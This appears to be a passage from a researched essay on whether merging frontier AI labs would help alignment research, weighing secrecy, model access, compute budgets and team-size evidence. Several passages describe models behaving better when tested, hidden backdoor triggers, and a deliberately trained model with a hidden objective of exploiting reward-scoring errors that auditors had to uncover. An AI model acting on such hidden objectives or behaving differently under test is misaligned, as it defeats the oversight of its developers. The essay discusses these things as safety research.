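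Cotra was arguing for "total research transparency," a proposal to open companies' AI research to everyone, and so had a reason to stress the drawbacks of the current system. But METR acknowledges similar limits in its own report. Any company could have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except where the report notes otherwise, though what counted as important was a judgment call. The main drawback seems to have been that, for months, few people could check or improve the reasoning.

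A merger would solve this problem for people who joined the new organization. An alignment researcher from Google could ask a colleague from OpenAI how a model was trained. METR would still be an outsider, although it would deal with one group of lawyers instead of four. A refusal would also affect METR more. If one of the four companies had withdrawn from the 2026 project, METR could still have reported on the other three, but it would have nothing to report on if a single merged developer withdrew.

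### What secrecy and restrictions have cost elsewhere

Nobody has measured how much secrecy slows alignment research, but economists have measured the effect of restricted information in other fields. *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (Williams, 2013) studied human genes that the company Celera sequenced before the public Human Genome Project did, and found that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by about 20% to 30%.

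Celera published its draft of the human genome in 2001. Companies had to negotiate a license to use the data commercially until the public project had sequenced the same genes, which took up to two years. The restrictions covered 1,682 genes, about 6% of those known. By 2009, Celera genes had averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of Celera genes were used in a diagnostic test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

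That comparison could be misleading, because the public project had deliberately targeted medically important genes and left Celera with less promising ones. Williams therefore followed individual genes over time, and found that research on a gene increased once the restrictions ended. Williams also compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003. Annual publications on the later group soon caught up, but accumulated knowledge about those genes did not. The results were consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year of restrictions.

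Anyone could look at Celera's data, and academics could use them for noncommercial research. An alignment result that a company never publishes is much less accessible, so the loss from withholding it could be well above 20% to 30%. If restrictions like Celera's left labs able to use 70% to 80% of one another's results, the four labs in the earlier example would still make more progress separately than merged at a λ of 0.5 or 0.75, provided that crowding happens inside organizations.

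The race may also have sped up the work. The public project moved its target for finishing from 2005 to 2003 after Celera entered, and many observers credit Celera for the change. Merging the two efforts at the start would have avoided the restrictions but might have produced the genome later.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2023) studies inventions that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. The patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, in fields including radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. It lifted nearly all of the orders at once in November 1945, so inventions from early in the war usually stayed secret for years, while those from 1945 came out after a few months. Gross used this difference to estimate the effect of longer secrecy, comparing each secret patent with others of the same type filed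 in the same year.

Among inventors who were not government research contractors, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited later than those filed in 1940. The difference came mainly from citations in patents filed three or four years afterward, which suggests that secrecy prevented a generation of follow-up inventions without permanently suppressing the original ideas. Companies that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields until at least 1960. Citation records begin only in 1947, and patents are an imperfect measure of invention, but books show a similar pattern, with new technical terms from secret patents becoming much more common once the orders ended.

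Gross found that secrecy had no detectable effect on citations of government research contractors' patents. The contractors could ask for permission to disclose secret inventions, especially to military suppliers, which may be why secrecy did less harm to work that built on theirs. Secrecy could also do less harm in an alignment project whose members shared results freely with each other but kept them from outsiders.

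### More sharing inside, less outside

A government that merged the frontier developers might well classify their work. Researchers with clearance could then read results that companies now keep from one another for commercial reasons, and results too dangerous to publish. But much of this advantage would disappear if each team could see only its own part of the project.

Researchers outside the project would lose access to whatever the companies now publish. By McAleese and Olson's counts, frontier developers employ between 14% and 42% of technical safety researchers, so 58% to 86% would be outside unless the project hired them. Researchers inside could still read outsiders' papers, but outsiders would know less about which problems the latest models had. Tan's team could test inoculation prompting on one of OpenAI's models because OpenAI sold access to it, and a classified project might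 not sell access.

Secrecy can also outlast the reason for it. During the war, lifting an individual secrecy order took two to six months and required all four reviewing agencies to agree, and officials tended to leave orders in place out of caution. By the end of 1945, fewer than 800 orders remained, most of them on nuclear energy patents. The security officers of a national AI project would probably see its frontier models as closer to nuclear energy than to synthetic rubber.

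Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued against this kind of secrecy in 2025 in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defined AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that is at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and warned that developing it in secret would increase the risk of losing control of it. One of his proposals was to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model a company uses internally, for red-teaming and alignment research. That is at least eight times the high estimate of the number of technical safety researchers, so most would have to come from other fields.

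Kokotajlo expected rivals to race about as hard as they could anyway, and pointed out that the Manhattan Project had kept its secrets from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. In the discussion of the essay, a critic doubted that American companies spied on one another as well as the Soviets had, and replied that openness would speed up competitors as well as alignment researchers. Rivals would learn which research directions worked from published internal measurements and employees' accounts, which would also help them raise money. They could also train their own models on the outputs of any models they were allowed to use. If that brought dangerous systems closer, alignment researchers would have less time to use the extra information.

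A defender of the proposal answered that the main question was whether companies would spend more on safety if their American rivals were further behind. The critic was somewhat sympathetic to the idea that openness would increase safety spending, but worried that it could disadvantage the more careful companies if those that spend most on protecting their secrets also spend most on safety.

The two sides came closer on misuse. The critic objected to sharing models that lack the usual refusals because nobody can check whether a user's activity is malicious. But the critic agreed that monitoring could work very well under the proposal, especially if each researcher's usage was limited and people, with AI help, checked about one transcript in a thousand. The two sides did not settle how much faster rivals would move, which the critic thought might be the crux of the disagreement.

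## What do frontier model access and large-scale compute add?

Even if alignment researchers knew everything a rival company had discovered, they might be unable to build on it without access to that company's model or enough chips to run the next experiment. A merger would give its members access to both. How much this would help varies a great deal between experiments, since some only require querying a model, while others require control over how a developer trains its next one.

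### From sending questions to changing a training run

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes what outside testers lose when a company shows them only a model's outputs. It places grey-box access between black-box and white-box access. Grey-box access reveals limited internal information, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to training data, code and the results of internal tests. Alignment researchers need slightly finer categories, because companies sometimes offer one kind of access without the others.

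A researcher who can only send inputs and read outputs can still measure how often a model cheats on coding tasks, or try to provoke it into lying. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for this kind of testing because the results show how the system would behave in practice, queries are easy to repeat, and the method doesn't depend on how a particular model works inside. Google went further in 2021, while lobbying the European Union over its AI law, and argued that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

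Their main objection is that nobody can try every input. Testers have to guess which ones matter, so they can miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Outputs also don't show whether a refusal came from the model or from a separate filter. If a filter blocked the answer, a model that tried to help with an attack would look as safe as one that declined. A model may also behave better when it recognizes a test than it does in ordinary use.

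Fine-tuning, or further training on new examples, lets researchers study where bad behavior comes from. Tan's team used it to test inoculation prompting on an OpenAI model without access to the weights. With only a model's outputs, the team might have noticed malicious behavior but couldn't have trained one version with the extra instruction and another without it. Fine-tuning can also bring out harmful abilities that a model has but doesn't normally show.

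A researcher with a model's weights can observe its internal activity as it answers a question. The 2026 work on predicting which instructions undo inoculation prompting depended on this, as do Google DeepMind's probes. The weights also make attacks more efficient, because the researcher can calculate how each small change to the input would alter the output instead of trying changes more or less at random. The researcher can also suppress the internal activity that occurs when the model recognizes a test, then check whether it still behaves well.

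Outsiders can do all of this on open-weight models, which is why so much interpretability research comes from universities and nonprofits.

To study how a model came to be the way it is, researchers need more than its weights. They also need its training data and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. By testing successive checkpoints, they can find when a behavior first appeared and examine the data the model was training on at the time. Most open-weight models come without either, though the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, has released both for its OLMo models.

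Anthropic tested the value of deeper access in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the systems that score models' answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. Four teams are a small sample, and because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, the exercise doesn't show which of the two they needed.

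The deepest level of access is the ability to change a training run. To find out whether a model would be safer if it had not been trained on certain documents, researchers have to train it twice, with and without those documents, and compare the results. The 2025 work that applied inoculation prompting to reinforcement learning also required this access, because it changed the model's instructions during training. University teams can run such experiments only on small models.

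A frontier developer's alignment researchers can already get most of this access to their own company's models. A merger would extend it to the other members' models. A Google researcher who found a pattern inside Gemini could look for it in Claude, which is a good way to tell whether a finding applies to language models in general or only to one. That advantage would disappear if the merged organization later trained only one model. Outside researchers would benefit only if the organization hired them or let them in. OpenAI began letting in four assessment groups in November 2026, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

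### The smallest useful experiment

Studying an existing model often takes little compute. Training a new frontier model takes a lot, though less than many outsiders assumed. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates had usually been too high.

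Other developers may need more compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that labs usually keep these figures secret for competitive reasons, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic doesn't know its competitors' figures but believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10^25 operations, a tenth of Kaplan's upper figure, takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million. An experiment that compares two ways of training needs two such runs, so it costs about $28 million. Doing only one of the runs would be of very little use, because there would be nothing to compare it with.

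Now give each of four labs a yearly budget for comparisons of this size:

| Each lab's budget | Comparisons by four separate labs | Comparisons by one merged lab |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 0 | 0 |
| $10 million | 0 | 1 |
| $20 million | 0 | 2 |
| $30 million | 4 | 4 |
| $50 million | 4 | 7 |
| $100 million | 12 | 14 |

If each lab has $20 million, none can run the experiment alone, but a merged lab can run it twice. At $5 million each, pooling doesn't help because even the combined budget is too small. At $100 million each, the separate labs can already run the experiment twelve times in total, and pooling adds only two more runs.

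The zeros in the table somewhat overstate the loss. A lab with $10 million could spend it on smaller experiments, or save for three years and run the large one, although by then the model it wanted to study would be out of date. The fours understate the loss, because four labs that can each afford one comparison might all choose the same one, whereas a merged lab could run four different ones.

Whether a lab needs experiments this large depends on how well small ones predict their results. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods whose benefits grow with the compute used in training. Davidson's example uses invented numbers for "mixture of experts," a design in which only part of a network processes each piece of text. The design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient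 at 10^25. A lab that could run only the smaller test would probably drop the idea.

The opposite pattern would be more dangerous in alignment. A method could work well on small models and fail on large ones, perhaps because only large models are capable enough to get around it. A lab that had tested it only on small models would trust it too much.

Davidson asks whether AI could rapidly accelerate its own development, and concludes that scale-dependent methods would probably slow this only slightly, given how companies are likely to measure progress. This is somewhat reassuring for capabilities research, where companies can retest a method every few months as their models grow, but independent alignment teams have no large models of their own on which to retest methods.

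However, most alignment experiments don't require training a model from scratch. Kaplan explains that developers first pretrain a model on huge amounts of text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it, among other things, to be helpful and honest. A researcher who wants to improve the second stage can start from a pretrained model. Reinforcement learning can still take a lot of compute, because the model has to attempt many tasks, some of them long.

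At the other extreme, fine-tuning on a small set of examples costs very little. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so fine-tuning an open-weight model with 70 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4 × 10^18 operations. At the same price as before, that is three chip-hours, or $6. Real experiments waste some time and need test runs, but even at ten times the cost, a team could try a hundred variations for $6,000. Experiments like those on inoculation prompting cost about this much when they use open-weight models, so combining four budgets would hardly change how many of them researchers could run.

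Black-box tests can need almost as little compute, though long agent tasks need more. Anthropic has pointed out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training frontier models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). The case for pooling compute therefore rests on a fairly small group of experiments, such as changing what a large model learns in pretraining, testing training methods at full scale and building interpretability tools for the largest models. These experiments may be especially important because they show whether findings from work that used less compute hold for frontier models.

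### Can more researchers make up for less compute?

If clever researchers could always find a cheaper experiment, a shortage of compute would be only an inconvenience. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. For L researchers and K units of compute, a common formula is:

output = (a × L^ρ + (1 − a) × K^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

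The number a sets the weight of researchers relative to compute. When σ is very large, the two are interchangeable, so a lab can make up for missing chips by hiring researchers. When σ is close to 0, the scarcer input determines the output, and adding more of the other has no effect.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, for frontier AI companies in two ways. In their baseline estimate, compute and researchers were strong substitutes. The alternative, which allows for the growing size of frontier experiments, put σ at about 0, meaning that compute and researchers can barely substitute for each other.

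The two versions give different results because they measure compute differently. Computation has become much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries, and companies have bought far more of it per researcher. In the baseline version, companies therefore appear to be substituting compute for researchers. But frontier models have also grown. If a company has ten times as much research compute and a frontier model takes ten times as much to train, the company can still run only as many full-scale experiments as before. In the other version, which measures compute by the number of full-scale experiments it allows, compute hasn't become nearly as cheap or plentiful, and the apparent substitution disappears.

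Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their data are limited, especially on research compute and wages, and they studied AI research in general, most of which is about capabilities. In alignment research, ingenuity can probably make up for a lack of compute in some cases but not in others. A researcher short of compute can sometimes find a $6 experiment that answers nearly the same question as an expensive one. But researchers can't find out how a change in pretraining affects a frontier model if nobody can afford to pretrain one.

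An estimate between these extremes comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose model appears in Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. It makes software progress proportional to:

labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

When σ is 1, doubling the researchers alone raises progress by 46%, doubling the compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles it. Tadepalli argues that growth in research compute explains much of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's AI research that METR had attributed mostly to AI itself.

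The value of σ matters for pooling mainly when teams have different ratios of researchers to compute. Suppose one team has 90 researchers and 10 units of compute, and another has 10 researchers and 90 units. To isolate the effect of this difference, we ignore crowding and assume that the teams share all their results.

| How easily one input replaces the other | Two separate teams, combined | One pooled team | Gain |
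|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (σ = 0) | 20 | 100 | 5 times |
| Greenblatt's formula (σ = 1) | 60 | 100 | 1.7 times |
| Perfectly | 100 | 100 | none |

If both teams had 50 researchers and 50 units, pooling would bring no gain in any row. This weakens the argument for merging frontier developers in particular, because they all have researchers and a lot of compute. The greatest mismatch is between those companies and everyone else. By McAleese's count, more than half of the field's technical researchers work at nonprofits and startups, most of which have far fewer chips than a frontier developer. Merging the companies would not change this, but lending chips to independent teams would reduce the mismatch.

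Extra compute also becomes less useful if the number of people stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues argue that when AI systems can do only part of the research process, human labor becomes the bottleneck as the compute for running them grows. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats experimental compute as another possible bottleneck, but leaves it out of its model of AI-driven research. Neither work deals specifically with alignment.

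Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in models' abilities, but that compute was still "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. If alignment research works similarly, a merged organization would get more from its combined chips by running many experiments than by training one enormous model.

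### Would the compute reach alignment teams?

The calculations so far assume that alignment researchers in a merged organization would keep all the compute they brought. The history of OpenAI's Superalignment team is a reason to doubt this assumption.

When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on controlling AI systems smarter than people. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to this. Kahn relied on about half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team, and OpenAI did not respond to requests for comment.

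The team got its compute through OpenAI's ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. The team published a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had blocked its more ambitious ideas.

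A 2026 New Yorker investigation reported that the team got only about 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware, according to a summary in the technology newsletter Tech Brew. Getting 20% would have given the team ten to twenty times as much compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, the same number of researchers would then have made about three to four times as much progress. The formula describes AI research in general, so this is only an indication of how much progress the refusals may have prevented.

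Kahn's sources disagreed about the cause. Most said the problems got worse after November 2023, when Ilya Sutskever, who led the team with Jan Leike, voted as a board member to fire chief executive Sam Altman. Altman soon returned, Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to secure its compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. Either way, the team had to bargain internally for compute despite the company's public promise.

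The promise was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had explained whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% or 2% at first and most of it at the end. The words "secured to date" also tied the amount to the compute OpenAI had in 2023. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis by Josh You for the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending triples every year. If its compute grew at that rate, OpenAI could have kept its promise under the 5%-a-year reading while the team's share of total compute fell from 5% in the first year to less than 0.2% in the fourth.

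When Leike resigned in May 2024, complaining that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute," it had about 25 other members. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was folding the team into its wider research efforts. Holmes's *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* takes seriously the possibility that this arrangement could help, while agreeing that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Alignment researchers who work alongside the people training a model may get to use its compute without a budget of their own, but they then have no reserved share to defend when a product deadline approaches.

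In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies disclose how they divide their compute, along with other measures of AI development. Anthropic estimated that about 6% of its compute for AI research and development went to safety research from July 13 to 20. IT之家 reports that this estimate was conservative because it excluded compute for safety classifiers and for work that improved both safety and capabilities.

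Press accounts differ on what a second number, 12%, measures. IT之家 describes it as safety's share of the research done by AI systems, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of research compute that went to AI-driven work of all kinds.

The 6% can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 20%, because it covers one week, counts only research compute and relies on Anthropic's own classification of its work. But it still represents a lot of money. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion from July through September 2026. If half of that paid for research and development, and the July share was typical, safety research received about $300 million in the quarter. At the prices assumed earlier, this would pay for ten of the $28 million comparisons, or one at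 10^26 operations. Anthropic could therefore run all but the largest alignment experiments without merging with anyone. A smaller developer, or one that gives safety a much smaller share, might not be able to.

Some of the compute that companies use for safety goes to monitoring rather than research. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI introduced a monitoring system in August 2026 that adds about 20% to the compute needed for the work it covers. Monitoring protects against misbehavior by models already running, and its records may be useful to researchers, but it doesn't give an alignment team chips for new experiments. A merged organization could therefore use a lot of compute for monitoring and very little for alignment research.

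A merger's effect on alignment compute depends on the share the new management chooses. If two labs with equal compute give alignment 6% and 1% of it, they give alignment 3.5% of their combined compute. Alignment compute would rise by 71% if the merged lab kept the 6% share, and fall by 43% if it chose 2%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* assumes that a profit-maximizing developer divides labor and compute to maximize research output. Even a developer that did this perfectly might give alignment little of either if the output it valued was mostly more capable models.

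The founders of a merged organization could reserve a share of its compute for alignment in advance, and Anthropic's September analysis mentions reserving compute for safety as an option, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's experience suggests that the agreement would have to specify what total the share is calculated from, when the team receives the compute, and on what hardware. It would also have to let someone outside management check that the terms are met. Even written terms may not be enough. Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before leading Anthropic, had pressed for a "merge and assist" clause in OpenAI's charter, under which the company would stop competing with a rival that was closer to building AGI safely and give it OpenAI's resources. As Microsoft's 2019 investment was closing, Amodei discovered that Microsoft had obtained the power to veto any such merger, Tech Brew reports.

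## When does adding researchers to one organization stop helping?

Estimates of λ for whole industries can't show how much efficiency large organizations lose as they grow, so studies of individual teams, grants and companies are more useful. Nobody has measured how an alignment team's output changes as it grows, so the evidence comes from software, university science, drug development and telecommunications.

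### Brooks's law

In the 1960s Fred Brooks managed the development of OS/360, an operating system for IBM computers. He added programmers when the project fell behind schedule, and later concluded that this had delayed it further. In *The Mythical Man-Month*, his 1975 book about the experience, he stated what is now called Brooks's law: "Adding manpower to a late software project makes it later." He called this an "outrageous oversimplification," but gave three reasons why it is often true.

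Newcomers have to learn about a project before they can contribute, and teaching them takes time from the people already working on it. Suppose ten people are a month away from finishing, and five more join. If each newcomer spends a month learning and takes up half of one colleague's time, the team does only three quarters of the remaining work that month and finishes about five days late. If the original ten had needed two months, the enlarged team would have finished about five days early. In this example, adding people speeds up the work only if the original team needs more than a month and a half to finish.

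Some tasks also can't be divided. Brooks's example was that nine women can't make a baby in one month. Similarly, if researchers need the result of one training run to design the next, adding researchers won't make the first run finish sooner.

Finally, people in a larger group have more colleagues to keep informed. The number of possible pairs among n people is:

n(n − 1)/2

Fifty people form 1,225 pairs. If they work in ten teams of five, and only the team leads talk to other teams' leads, 145 pairs talk to each other, ten inside each team and 45 among the leads.

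Suppose keeping up with one colleague takes 1% of a person's time, or 24 minutes of a 40-hour week. The table shows how much time is left for research, measured in full-time researchers.

| People | Everyone keeps up with everyone | Teams of five, linked through their leads |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 47.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 92.2 |

Without separate teams, the group gets the most done at about 50 people. At 100, its members spend nearly all their time talking to one another. In real organizations, managers divide people into teams long before the group gets that big.

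With separate teams, though, a researcher who hears about the others only through a lead may never learn that someone on another team has already tried the same experiment. By McAleese's counts, the 85 safety researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI form 1,320 possible pairs within their own companies. A merger would raise this to 3,570. The researchers in the 2,250 new pairs could discover that they are duplicating each other's work, but their meetings would take time away from research.

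Brooks's law is about late projects. People who join early have time to make up for the hours spent training them, and people who already know the system need little training. The law also hardly applies when the work is easy to divide. Red-teamers can each try to provoke a model in a different way, but theorists working on a single proof have a harder time splitting it up.

A merger would mostly bring together experienced alignment researchers, so it would require less training than hiring graduates. But an Anthropic researcher would still have to learn Google's code, tools and models. If governments merged the developers in an emergency because alignment had fallen behind the models' abilities, they would be adding people to a late project.

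### Do larger software teams get more done?

Open-source software provides an unusually detailed record of teamwork, because sites such as GitHub store every batch of changes to a program, called a commit, along with its author. Two research groups used these records to study how output depends on team size, and reached opposite conclusions.

*How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output across 164 software projects grew on average as the number of people to the power of 4/3, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much. This would be a λ well above 1. The paper measured output as the number of commits in a five-day window and compared it with the number of people active in the same window.

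They suggested two explanations. Programmers may stimulate one another, so that one person's change prompts several others. If so, merging teams could raise their output. Alternatively, because a few people make most of the contributions, a larger group may be more likely to include one of them. A merger wouldn't help in that case, because it would only bring together prolific people who were already working elsewhere.

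The advantage of larger groups also shrank as they grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that the exponent fell to about 1 or less once more than 30 to 50 people were active. A merged alignment group of 85 people would probably be too large to benefit unless it worked in smaller teams.

Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer (2015), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, studied 58 GitHub projects with more than 30,000 developers and found the opposite, that output grew more slowly than team size. They measured output by the number of characters each commit changed, so that a new feature counted for more than a corrected typo. Total output grew as team size to the power of 0.14, so doubling a team raised its output by only 10%. When they counted commits instead, the increase was 19%. They counted people as team members for 295 days after a commit, since anyone inactive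 for longer had less than a 10% chance of coming back.

Among the large projects that fitted the model best, doubling the team went with anything from an 84% rise in total output to a fall of nearly half. Scholtes and colleagues also tracked how often developers changed lines that someone else had written. These overlaps grew faster than the number of people, which fits Brooks's explanation but doesn't prove that coordination caused the fall in productivity.

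The two groups disagreed partly because they defined a team differently. As a project accumulates occasional contributors, the 295-day definition makes its team larger even if most of them do nothing that week. The five-day definition avoids this problem, but deadlines may bias its results. In the week before a release, more people may turn up and each may work harder, which would look like a benefit of a larger team even if the deadline were the cause.

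The two studies also looked at projects of different sizes. Of the 164 projects in the 2014 study, 134 had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues chose only projects with more than 50. Maillart and Sornette thought this could explain much of the disagreement.

In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) tested that idea by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. With the 2014 study's method, output appeared to rise faster than team size in 55 of the 58 projects Scholtes and colleagues had used. With the Scholtes method, the reverse appeared in 130 of the 159 projects from the 2014 study that Gut and Goldman could locate. The results therefore depended more on the method than on the projects.

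Gut and Goldman found a likely source of bias in each method. The 2014 study seems to have dropped results that were not statistically significant, which removed many of the weakest effects and raised the average. The Scholtes analysis included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes them look extremely productive. Even after Gut and Goldman corrected for both problems, output rose faster than team size in about 85% of projects by one method and about 37% by the other.

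*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) gives a more careful estimate, although three of its four authors also wrote the Scholtes paper. It samples 201 projects across ten size bands, from teams of two to teams of more than 1,000, and excludes unusually large and small commits. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling a team's size reduced output per person by 22% to 30%. Total output would therefore rise by 40% to 56%, equivalent to a λ between 0.49 and 0.64.

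This estimate measures crowding inside a team, so it can be used in the earlier break-even formula. It implies that merging four equal labs slows progress if each lab can already use more than about 32% to 48% of what each of the others finds.

Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person. Adding two measures of how people worked together raised the share explained to nearly half. Output per person was lower in teams whose members spent more time changing other people's code, and higher in teams where each member worked with more colleagues. How a merged organization divided its work could therefore matter as much as its headcount.

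Even the raw data are less reliable than they look. In *Oops!...I did it again*, Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025) repeated three influential studies of software development using four tools for extracting project histories. The choice of tool changed the overall conclusion of one of the studies.

A merged lab would employ people full-time, so commercial projects are a closer comparison than open-source ones, whose contributors are often volunteers who come and go. Scholtes and colleagues cite a study of more than 4,000 commercial projects, which concluded that "doubling the team size does not halve the time required." They also cite a study of 99 European Space Agency projects, which found that larger teams were less productive. But Gut and Goldman describe an analysis of industry data that usually found no reliable advantage or disadvantage of scale.

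All these studies count code or finished software. An alignment researcher who spends three months showing that a popular method doesn't work may change very few lines of code, so the exact exponents are only a rough guide to alignment research. Still, the studies make it hard to defend a λ close to 1 for large teams.

### Do bigger grants produce more science?

Studies of research funding measure scientific output more directly, through papers and citations. *Big Science vs. Little Science* (Fortin and Currie, 2013) examined how the output of 374 Canadian university researchers in animal biology, chemistry and ecology varied with the size of their grants from the national science council.

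Researchers with twice the funding published 32% more papers in biology, 79% more in chemistry and 31% more in ecology. They published 16% to 35% more very highly cited papers. Total citations in chemistry rose slightly faster than funding, but the difference was not statistically significant. Funding explained at most 28% of the differences between researchers.

Fortin and Currie also compared one researcher who had a large grant with two who each had half as much. Between them, the two produced 20% more high-impact papers. The best paper by the researcher with the large grant received 14% fewer citations on average than the best paper by the other two. Results varied so much from person to person that funding two researchers was better than funding one. If alignment is a best-shot problem, in which the best result matters most, this is a reason to keep funding several teams.

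Better researchers may get larger grants, which would make large grants look more productive than they are. Fortin and Currie therefore also followed researchers whose funding changed. Those who received more money did not, on average, publish more afterward.

*Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns* (Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues, 2016) used a much larger sample of 12,720 researchers in Quebec. Researchers with twice the funding produced only 6% to 25% more output, depending on the field and measure (exponents of 0.079 to 0.321).

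However, these estimates depend heavily on a few unusual people. In the natural sciences and engineering, removing 60 of 3,142 researchers raised the exponent for papers from 0.32 to 0.92. For highly cited papers it rose from 0.24 to 1.22, which would mean that concentrating money produced more of them. The people removed included the 20 best-funded researchers in the field, who had received 40 times as much money as their colleagues and published only five times as many papers. But many of the best-funded researchers were deans or department heads, who may have helped win grants that other people then used.

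The wider literature mostly supports smaller grants. *Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 papers, 19 of which studied how grant size relates to scientific performance. Seventeen of those found that larger grants had no effect, a negative effect, or benefits that shrank or leveled off above some threshold. The other two found that larger grants helped, but didn't check whether the benefit eventually declined.

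The funding level at which returns diminish varies widely. In one American program, labs gained little from funding above about $300,000, and their output fell when funding exceeded about $750,000. In another, returns began to diminish at about $4.5 million per project. Grants can also be too small, since a group needs enough people and equipment to do anything useful. Several studies in the review found that teams of around five to eight people were the most productive.

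Larger grants help most when research needs expensive equipment or a combination of skills that no small group has. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* gives telescopes, particle accelerators and supercomputers as examples of resources scientists can share. Aagaard and colleagues report that funding for large "centers of excellence" in Japan was associated with higher output in four of eight fields. A study of similar centers in Scandinavia found that they helped less recognized groups more than already successful ones. This suggests that a small alignment team might gain more from joining a large organization than Anthropic's or Google DeepMind's team would.

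Most of this research concerns how much money one scientist or group controls, and a merger doesn't have to change that. A merged organization with 20 team leads, each with their own budget, would resemble a funder that gives 20 moderate grants. The evidence counts more strongly against a merger whose managers put most of the compute into one or two favored projects. The exception would be an experiment that no smaller budget could pay for, such as a $28 million comparison of two training runs.

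Aagaard and colleagues left out studies of entire institutions, which have conflicting findings. Marginal Revolution's *Is NIH funding seeing diminishing returns?* (2018) quotes a study of American institutions that received between $3 million and $440 million a year from the National Institutes of Health. The institutions with more funding produced less per dollar. An older study cited by Mongeon and colleagues found that universities' publications rose roughly in proportion to their research spending. But departments at a large university mostly choose their own research, so even a proportional increase wouldn't show that one centrally managed lab could grow without losing efficiency.

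### What happens when companies merge or break up?

*How Mergers Affect Innovation* (Haucap, Rasch and Stiebale, 2019) found that after competing drug companies in Europe merged, innovation tended to fall at both the merged company and its remaining competitors.

The main difficulty is that companies don't merge at random. A drug company may look for a partner because it is running out of promising drugs, in which case its patenting would have fallen anyway. Haucap and colleagues therefore compared merging companies with similar ones that stayed independent. They also used instrumental variables, which rely on an outside factor that makes a merger more likely but doesn't directly affect innovation. However, companies that look alike on paper can have very different prospects, and it is hard to be sure that the outside factor affects innovation only through mergers.

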